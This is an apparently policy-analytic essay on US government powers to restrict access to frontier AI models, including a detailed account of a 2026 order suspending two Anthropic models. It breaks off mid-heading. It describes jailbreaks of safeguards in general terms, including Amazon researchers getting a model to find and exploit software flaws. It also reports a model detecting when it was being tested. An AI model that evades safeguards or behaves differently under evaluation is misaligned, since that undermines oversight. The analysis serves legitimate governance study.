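# Government powers to restrict access to frontier AI models: justification, design, and the choice between broad and targeted restrictions

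## What it means to restrict access to an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An access restriction is a government measure that limits who, if anyone, may use such a model, which functions they may use, or when. The United States began to impose these restrictions in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The effectiveness of such measures depends heavily on where the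 model is running and who else has a copy.

### How people reach a model

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Most people who use a frontier model have only remote access to it. They type into an app or write software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and computers under the developer's control send back the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, places remote access within a range that runs from models nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, code and training data anyone can download.

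Under remote access, the developer can still update the model's filters, monitor its use, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down after release (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A government that can compel the developer can therefore have any of these things done quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the shutdown that evening.

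Resale complicates access restrictions because cloud providers sell access to other companies' models, and software firms build those models into their own products. A programmer or a sales team may therefore depend on a model without having an account with its developer. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every direct and indirect connection to the suspended models and to check whether a supplier could continue routing requests to them. If a developer withdraws a model from everyone, it can close the resale channels along with its own. If only some people lose access, the developer has to rely on each reseller to know who its users are, and many resellers will not know their users' nationality.

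An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Once people have downloaded the weights, their access cannot be switched off. They can copy the model, alter it and run it on their own machines, where the developer can neither see nor stop them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined one needs only a single surviving copy. A government can prevent or delay the publication of weights, but no government can recall them afterwards, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the risks then spread across borders. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same result. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such theft, although research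 suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Open-weight models also limit how long a restriction on a closed model is useful. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. That estimate is for general capability, and the lag in any one dangerous skill could be shorter or longer. Still, it suggests that withdrawing a closed model often delays access to its capabilities by months rather than years, unless something also holds back open models. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework the US administration drew up in August 2026 leaves out open models, and that its reliance on voluntary cooperation makes it a poor fit for Chinese developers, who produce some of the most advanced open models.

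### When a government can act

Before a model is released, a government can test it and then seek to have it changed, delayed or withheld. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given it models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours keeping the arrangement voluntary. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, called for a broader voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to the most capable models for up to 30 days.

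Restricting a model before release causes the public little disruption, because no customer loses a tool already in use. But good evidence is hard to get at this stage, because pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A government that requires proof of safety before release could therefore wait indefinitely.

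A staged release gives a model first to a small vetted group and later to the public. Developers sometimes choose to do this so they can find faults while few people can exploit them. A government can also restrict access this way by influencing who is in the first group and how long that stage lasts. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that GPT-5.6 went first to around 20 companies, each approved by the government. The administration lifted the limits in early July after CAISI had tested the model, according to an Axios *Scoop* (2026).

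After a model is released, governments have much more evidence to consider, including actual misuse, but restricting access is also much more disruptive because businesses have built the model into their work. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A model can be withdrawn after release only if the developer has not released the weights. A restriction on an open-weight model can therefore be fully effective only if it is imposed before the weights are published.

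Developers also use new models internally, sometimes extensively, and a restriction can apply to that use as well as to public release. The June order, for example, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### Orders, licence requirements and requests

An order requires a company to do something or to stop doing something, and the company faces penalties if it disobeys. A licence requirement forbids an act until the government permits it. The company has to apply for permission, and the act stays forbidden while the government hasn't answered.

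American export controls work mostly through licence requirements. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate technology exports, chiefly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them. It can also notify a single company, in a private "is-informed" letter, that specified exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the power to issue such letters as a likely basis for the June order, whose text the government had not published. If that is right, the order imposed a licence requirement that amounted to a ban for as long as Anthropic had no licence.

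An export licence is narrower than a general licensing requirement, under which a developer may not release a model to anyone, at home or abroad, until a government approves it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* treats Executive Order 14409 as not imposing such a requirement. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the administration has imposed one in practice.

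They can disagree because of the third instrument, the request. A request creates no legal duty, so a company's reason to comply is what it expects to happen if it refuses. The Brennan Center, in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), observes that under the voluntary process developers could apparently release their models despite the government's concerns, but know they might face legal and financial retaliation. The White House approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

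A request can also be vaguer than an order. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that Executive Order 14409 provides for "trusted partners" who receive a model early, but does not define them or set a date by which everyone else must get access. A developer and the government could in principle limit a model to those partners for as long as they both liked, without anyone ordering it.

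### Broad and targeted restrictions

A broad restriction applies to a whole model or a large class of users, whatever they use it for. The June order, for example, excluded every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

A targeted restriction applies only to particular users, uses, functions or places tied to an identified danger. Commerce has fairly regularly used is-informed letters this way, requiring American chip companies to obtain a licence before dealing with specific buyers that may have links to weapons of mass destruction. If the June order rested on the same power, officials chose to make it broad, since the legal instrument did not require it.

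### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers try to stop their models from helping with harmful tasks, and the strength of these safeguards affects whether a restriction is needed at all. They train a model to refuse certain requests, filter what users send and what the model produces, and monitor use for suspicious patterns so that they can close accounts. None of these safeguards is reliable alone, so developers combine them in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth. Open-weight models have much less protection, because whoever runs one can leave out the filters and the monitoring, and further training can undo the refusals.

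A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works only in specific cases and may get a user help with a single request. A universal jailbreak works very broadly and could give anyone who learns it the model's help across a whole field, such as offensive hacking. Anthropic said in its June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It added that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow ones, and that someone would probably find universal ones eventually. The company had an obvious interest in playing down a narrow jailbreak, but independent evidence supports the general point that safeguards are vulnerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a project in which members of the public contributed more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. It concludes that attacks have become harder but still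 succeed at a high rate.

A government learns little from the fact that a model can be jailbroken, since every model on the market can be. Marginal uplift, the help that a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what is already available elsewhere, matters more. Its size depends heavily on what counts as "elsewhere". New York's law on frontier models, in the text published by the New York State Senate, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models to which frontier models belong). A developer could not use that exception by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. One reason to be this strict is that if each new model need only be no worse than the last, or only slightly worse, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without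 any single release looking unacceptable.

### The United States before spring 2026

The federal government had already tried once to control access to frontier models, through their weights. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The law firm Steptoe described the part on weights as the first export control of its kind. Two days before the 15 May compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.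 The administration never completed the withdrawal. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still on the books but unenforced.

The states had meanwhile settled on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, prohibiting large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". An amended version signed on 27 March 2026 dropped that prohibition and moved close to California's law (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).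 From January 2027, developers who fail to publish or report as the New York law requires will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file to operate in New York, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. Neither state's law lets an official block a model for being too dangerous.

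### What the designer of such a power has to decide

Anyone designing a power to restrict access must first decide whether a government should have it at all, and the June order is the obvious test case. The next questions are whether existing export-control law supports such an order and whether officials may get the same result by request instead. The designer must also judge how much weight to give developers' views, which may change once a restriction applies to their own models.

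The power then needs limits. Its designer must decide how broad a restriction may be, what evidence is enough to trigger one, who can impose it, who reviews it and when it ends. Those choices must be written into a statute that a legislature will pass, and several bills already offer competing versions. Finally, the designer must arrange for someone to check afterwards whether a restriction reduced the risk, which is easier if the government recorded beforehand what it expected the restriction to prevent.

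## Whether governments should have this power at all

A government could require a licence for every release of a frontier model, or it could let developers release models freely and keep only an emergency power to step in when it finds a danger. The evidence so far supports an emergency power with firm limits, but not yet general licensing, mainly because nobody can measure what a licence would have to certify.

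### Harm to other people

A developer earns money when it releases a model. If the model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore release some models that leave the public worse off, so someone who answers to the public should be able to stop those releases. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate frontier models much as the United States regulates aircraft, adds that competition pushes developers to skimp on safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in October that the world should accept some bad things happening in return for AI's benefits. He may be right, but the people who would be harmed did not choose him to make that decision.

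David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks developers already have enough reason to be careful. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that they face massive product-liability claims if a model enables a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. He also said that if Anthropic and OpenAI find their unreleased models frightening, they can slow down without anyone's permission. His argument is good for harms that a court can trace to a developer and that the developer can pay for, but weaker for very large harms, because a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does.

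### Harm that nobody can undo

Insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if money can make up for a harm afterwards. No payment can make up for an engineered epidemic, so a government must be able to prevent such harms. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* uses this reasoning to call for licensing and a legal power to halt dangerous activity. Governments have usually waited to act. Doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times.

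The trouble with this argument is that anyone can imagine a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that a horrific imagined result should not by itself lead to the most restrictive response, and that regulators should also consider how people would react to the danger if it arose. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless, but a government that waits for clear evidence may systematically neglect some risks. When a harm would be irreversible, the government has reason to act on weaker evidence than a court would want, but it should still have to describe a credible route from the model to the harm.

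### A head start for defenders

A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find the flaws, write fixes and get them installed on every machine that matters. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers can strike while defenders are still making repairs. A government can remove that advantage by temporarily restricting the model to defenders.

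Anthropic tried something like this itself in April 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model from general release. Dean Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* describes how companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Project Glasswing, an effort to patch the flaws Mythos had found. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.

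This is the best argument for a restriction, but it supports only restrictions that leave defenders with access, and the US government has not always preserved that access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* reports that the White House refused when Anthropic wanted to bring more companies into Glasswing, and that the European Union had been pressing for access for its own key firms. The June order then led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reports an official's explanation that Fable had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, perhaps within weeks. Any bank or hospital that had been using the models to find its own weaknesses lost access to them in the meantime.

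A government could instead vary access by user. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three approaches to giving cyber defenders an advantage: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Under any of them, the advantage lasts only until an open-weight model can find the same flaws as the closed one. Attackers can then use the open-weight model, so keeping the closed one off the market no longer protects anyone.

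### What aircraft regulators measure

If a government can ground an airliner, it should arguably be able to withdraw an AI model that could kill as many people. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and many others have made the same comparison. But the FAA does two separate jobs. It certifies designs before airlines fly them, and it grounds aircraft that turn out to be dangerous.

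Certification depends on measurement. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a "catastrophic" failure condition is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A manufacturer must show that each such condition is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type. It must also show that no single failure could cause one, so a designer cannot rely on one very dependable part. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the maximum probability of failure for a critical function such as flight control at one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. If all aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, a failure that rare has roughly a one-in-ten chance of ever happening.

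Engineers calculate this from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts, because flying a test aircraft for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation works because engineers know how often the parts fail and what conditions the aircraft will meet, and can treat the failures as accidents.

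A frontier model has no parts with known failure rates, so testers have to sample the behaviour of the whole model. Even if it never failed, they would need about three billion random trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a billion. Existing models are nowhere near that reliable. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

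Under one proposal, a government would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of operating conditions, and testers would then use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. This would be a real improvement for systems like automatic braking, the proposal's test case. But the method deliberately excludes malicious attacks, and most of the proposed restrictions on frontier models are about misuse. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999,999 times in a million, an ordinary user will probably never see it fail, but an attacker can automate the search for the one phrasing that works, then reuse and share it.

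*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes closest to giving a failure rate for a frontier model. Its method has the new model respond to real conversations and counts how often it misbehaves. Its predictions were generally better than those from traditional tests, and the model had fewer clues that it was in a test. The method suits problems that turn up in ordinary use, but it is much less likely to catch an attack that nobody has tried yet.

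Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot yet rule one out, so the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as the Singapore Consensus notes. Some models also detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned this so often that Apollo's tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Even a perfect measure of ability would not show how much harm would follow once people have the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies that uncertainty as a special difficulty in deciding whether to release a model.

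A licensing law modelled on aircraft certification would therefore either set a standard no developer could show it had met or accept tests that do not establish safety. *Certified Safe*, which favours such a law, lists writing the requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main unsolved problems.

Grounding an aircraft requires much less. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The agency grounded the type in March 2019 because wreckage and satellite tracking suggested that the crashes might share a cause, though it had not established the cause or calculated a probability. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) still set out the findings, named the statute, and allowed special flights without passengers for repairs and testing. It also stated when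 the ban would end and how to challenge it in court.

This is a good precedent for an emergency power over AI models, except that the FAA acted after two crashes. If the first AI catastrophe could be far worse than a plane crash, a government would want to act on a near miss or a convincing demonstration, and that decision is easier to get wrong.

### What drug regulators can and cannot do

Drugs are the other popular comparison. In 1937 an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for safety, and shipped it around the country. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the remaining bottles. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe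 before selling it.

Carpenter and Ezell examine why this kind of approval works for drugs. The product is a specific molecule. Researchers know many of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and trials can usually detect them. The regulator can see that the trials took place, and it's difficult to sell a new medicine secretly. AI fits these conditions poorly. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so what people use may differ from what the regulator approved. Regulators also see far less of what AI developers do than of what banks or drug companies do.

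The FDA has limited authority over drugs already on sale. Its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010) states that the agency cannot order the recall of a human drug. It asks the company to recall the drug, and can seek seizure or an injunction if the company refuses. Congress added a mandatory recall power in 2018, but only for controlled substances, according to Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown*. The health secretary can also suspend a drug's approval over an "imminent hazard", after which the company gets a prompt hearing, according to eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. A closed AI model is much easier to withdraw than a drug because users hold no copies that need to be collected, but an open-weight model is much harder to withdraw.

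The history of drug regulation may be a better guide for AI than its present form. Carpenter and Ezell note that the 1906 drug law let the government remove products from the market but not block new ones. Regulators gained that power decades later, as pharmacology and statistics gave them better ways to judge drugs. AI regulation could develop in the same order, with governments first able to withdraw dangerous models, and requiring approval before release only if the tests become good enough to support it.

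### Objections to the power itself

A government can restrict the right models only if it can tell which ones are dangerous, and developers know far more about their models than officials do. Officials who aren't sure will tend to refuse approval, because the public notices disasters more readily than delayed benefits. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and takes the dangers seriously, thought in June that this was already happening. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it, so it would tell every developer "no" until it had a standard. He also wrote that senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI, the government's testing body, within days of hiring him.

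The power to refuse approval can itself give a regulator more information. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, a company that needs approval will run more tests than it otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely. But the government would need people who can interpret the results before it began licensing anything. Ball doubts that one body could cover the range of risks from such a general technology, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power in any case. Officials would need much less expertise to use an emergency power limited to a few named dangers, though they would still need enough to recognise a false alarm.

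Another objection is that an American order binds American companies but not Chinese developers or anyone who has already downloaded a capable open-weight model. If attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere, this objection is decisive, because the restriction does little except take a tool away from law-abiding users. If no equivalent exists yet, a delay of a few months can still be valuable, for the same reasons as a defensive head start. Mowshowitz supports a formal power that would be difficult to abuse, but accepts that any such system slows the spread of benefits and gives foreign customers a reason to avoid American models.

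Critics also warn of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. Eric Miller argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that a ten-person start-up cannot afford the extensive testing and compliance staff that Anthropic can. He adds that limits on open models would push smaller firms into buying access from companies like Anthropic. Sacks makes the same accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI.

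A law can spare smaller companies the heaviest duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would require large developers to undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain licensed outside assessors for continuing checks. But Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, which gives those figures, points out that a shortage of licensed assessors could still delay competitors. Regulatory capture is therefore a serious objection to licensing. It is a much weaker objection to an emergency power, which places no burden on a start-up until the government uses it, although large companies could still lobby for its use against a rival.

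### Objections to unlimited discretion

A developer's revenue depends on releasing models, so a government that controls release can make demands in return for approval. Loesel (2026) expects these demands to grow in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. Officials might begin by asking for safeguards against hacking, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. His example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then turned the register into a licensing system by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology.

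The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the US executive can remove a model without meeting fixed criteria, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal, so a president could punish a company for its opinions and call it safety. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". After the June order, Transformer found it hard to tell whether the administration had acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company it disliked. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI both ended through informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Such negotiations make it hard for outsiders to know whether a company gave anything up.

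A statute could supply everything that Cato finds missing. The 737 MAX order had a legal basis, published findings and a route to court. These objections are therefore mainly to unlimited discretion, although even a well-drafted statute would leave some of the problem in place. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug company with new products on the way has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge them. This incentive is useful when the regulator wants careful testing, but dangerous when it wants political loyalty. A court can review an order, but it will rarely hear about a favour that a company did to avoid one. The regulator's leverage is greatest under licensing, where a company needs permission for every launch.

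The power could also threaten free expression. People use AI models to write, research and argue, and Cato fears that a government would act against a model it considered "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation. A law could limit the power to specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and forbid officials to consider lawful opinions in a model's output. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the procedures of an approval system would protect developers sufficiently even if the First Amendment covers their models. But shutting down a whole model stops much lawful expression even when officials act honestly, which is a reason to prefer targeted restrictions.

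### What the alternatives leave uncovered

Disclosure rules place relatively little burden on developers, give everyone else better information, and help governments learn what to regulate. But they provide no way to stop a developer from releasing a model after publishing an alarming test result about it.

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm without requiring officials to judge each model. But it works slowly, and a developer's responsibility is hard to prove when the immediate cause of the harm is a criminal who used the model. It also gives a company little extra reason to avoid a disaster ten times larger than one that would already bankrupt it.

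Audits bring in outside experts, and Ball would have private bodies do much of the work of verifying safety claims. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) explains that the evaluator cannot block a release under OpenAI's proposal, whereas the government can under Anthropic's. It adds that most of what OpenAI's system would need does not exist yet. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, which would require no new law. Neither voluntary tests nor an audit without a veto can stop a release if the developer disagrees with unfavorable findings. This problem has already arisen, and an official told Axios that before the administration issued the June order, it had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release.

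Hardening the likely targets is the only one of these alternatives that also protects against foreign and open-weight models. Software companies can fix vulnerabilities faster, and firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. The Singapore Consensus gave this kind of resilience its own section in 2026 because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. But hardening takes time, and some old systems are very difficult to repair. A temporary restriction can provide some of that time, but if nobody uses it to make repairs, attackers will find the same weaknesses when a comparable open-weight model appears.

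## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Fable 5 had been available for less than four days when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it, and it stayed offline for nineteen days. The Commerce Department wrote to the company on 12, 26 and 30 June 2026. Reporters saw all three letters, so their main terms are fairly well documented. What happened in private is harder to establish, because most accounts come from anonymous people in the administration or close to Anthropic, and these accounts contradict each other.

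### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

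Fable's safeguards relied heavily on AI filters called classifiers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

Officials knew the release was coming. Anthropic had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute in the preceding weeks to test the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that nobody objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claims that the government explicitly approved the release. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the government gave approval or simply did not object.

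### Disputes before the release

Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over military use of the company's models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no American business had received that label before.

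Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) dates it to 3 March, but a letter to Congress dated 5 March, in FAI's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026), still called it "threatened", so the formal designation may have come slightly later.

Relations improved in April, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the talks, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026).

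Project Glasswing then caused a new dispute. It began with 12 American technology and financial firms and soon added about 40 software companies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the company then disclosed about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the South Korean firm without any such threat.

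The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, some officials wanted a restriction before anyone reported a jailbreak.

### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards within days of the release. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, as Anthropic later confirmed.

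Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. In a public response that Mowshowitz reproduced in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. Their sources said he first mentioned it on a scheduled White House call about something else, and that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. A source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico instead that the government had asked for the company's feedback. The Financial Times, which Mowshowitz quotes, put Jassy's conversation on Friday and reported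 that he had raised only general concerns. Thursday is more likely, since Politico and Axios also say Thursday and senior officials were already meeting about the problem on Friday morning. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios, which did not name them or describe what they had found.

### Friday 12 June

Bessent, Wiles and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were among those who met that morning. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

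The two sides disagree about what came next. A senior White House official said the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to work with it and used export controls as a last resort. People close to Anthropic said nobody had asked or begged. By their account, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it would not describe.

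Both sides agree that Amodei then spoke with senior officials. He joined three calls, argued that the bypass was narrow, and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model. The senior White House official said Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision". A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei at about noon and reached him within 75 minutes. That timing is consistent with a deadline given at around one o'clock, but is hard to reconcile with an official's claim to Axios that the two sides had talked for hours early on Friday.

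The 90 minutes probably began with the call that preceded the formal letter, because Axios' timeline separates the two and Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately. The Decoder instead reported that the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, at about 5:20 p.m. The 90-minute figure comes from anonymous people close to the company.

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company, until further notice, to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. He set out how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, though he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top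 AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes from a copy of the letter.

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because American export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. It covered both a customer in Paris and a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, even if the engineer worked for Anthropic.

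Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Lutnick may have intended the rule about foreign nationals to force a complete shutdown. People familiar with the call told The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, that when Amodei told Lutnick the order meant the model could not be out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

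Checking nationality was clearly a problem for Fable, which had a huge public audience, but less clearly one for Mythos, which only vetted organisations used. Those organisations also had foreign employees, but Commerce could have exempted the organisations and their staff from the start, as it did two weeks later. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked, but he saw no reason to include Mythos, because doing so stopped Glasswing partners' defensive work.

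### The reasons officials gave

Commerce declined to comment on the letter, and the government had still given no official explanation by 18 June, according to a press report on the website of the Office of Rep. Liccardo. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, gave the fullest account from a named person in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware quotes him as writing that the administration had then acted "reluctantly", and he said it wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

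Anonymous officials and people familiar with the government's thinking mostly complained about Anthropic's attitude. One said the government would never have issued the order if the company had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. They had some reason to be surprised, since Amodei had told them how dangerous his technology was but then would not withdraw a model over a reported flaw.

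Suspected Chinese access is the least well supported of the reported reasons. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it had gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge found that the story had confused the order with an incident from weeks earlier.

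### How dangerous the bypass was

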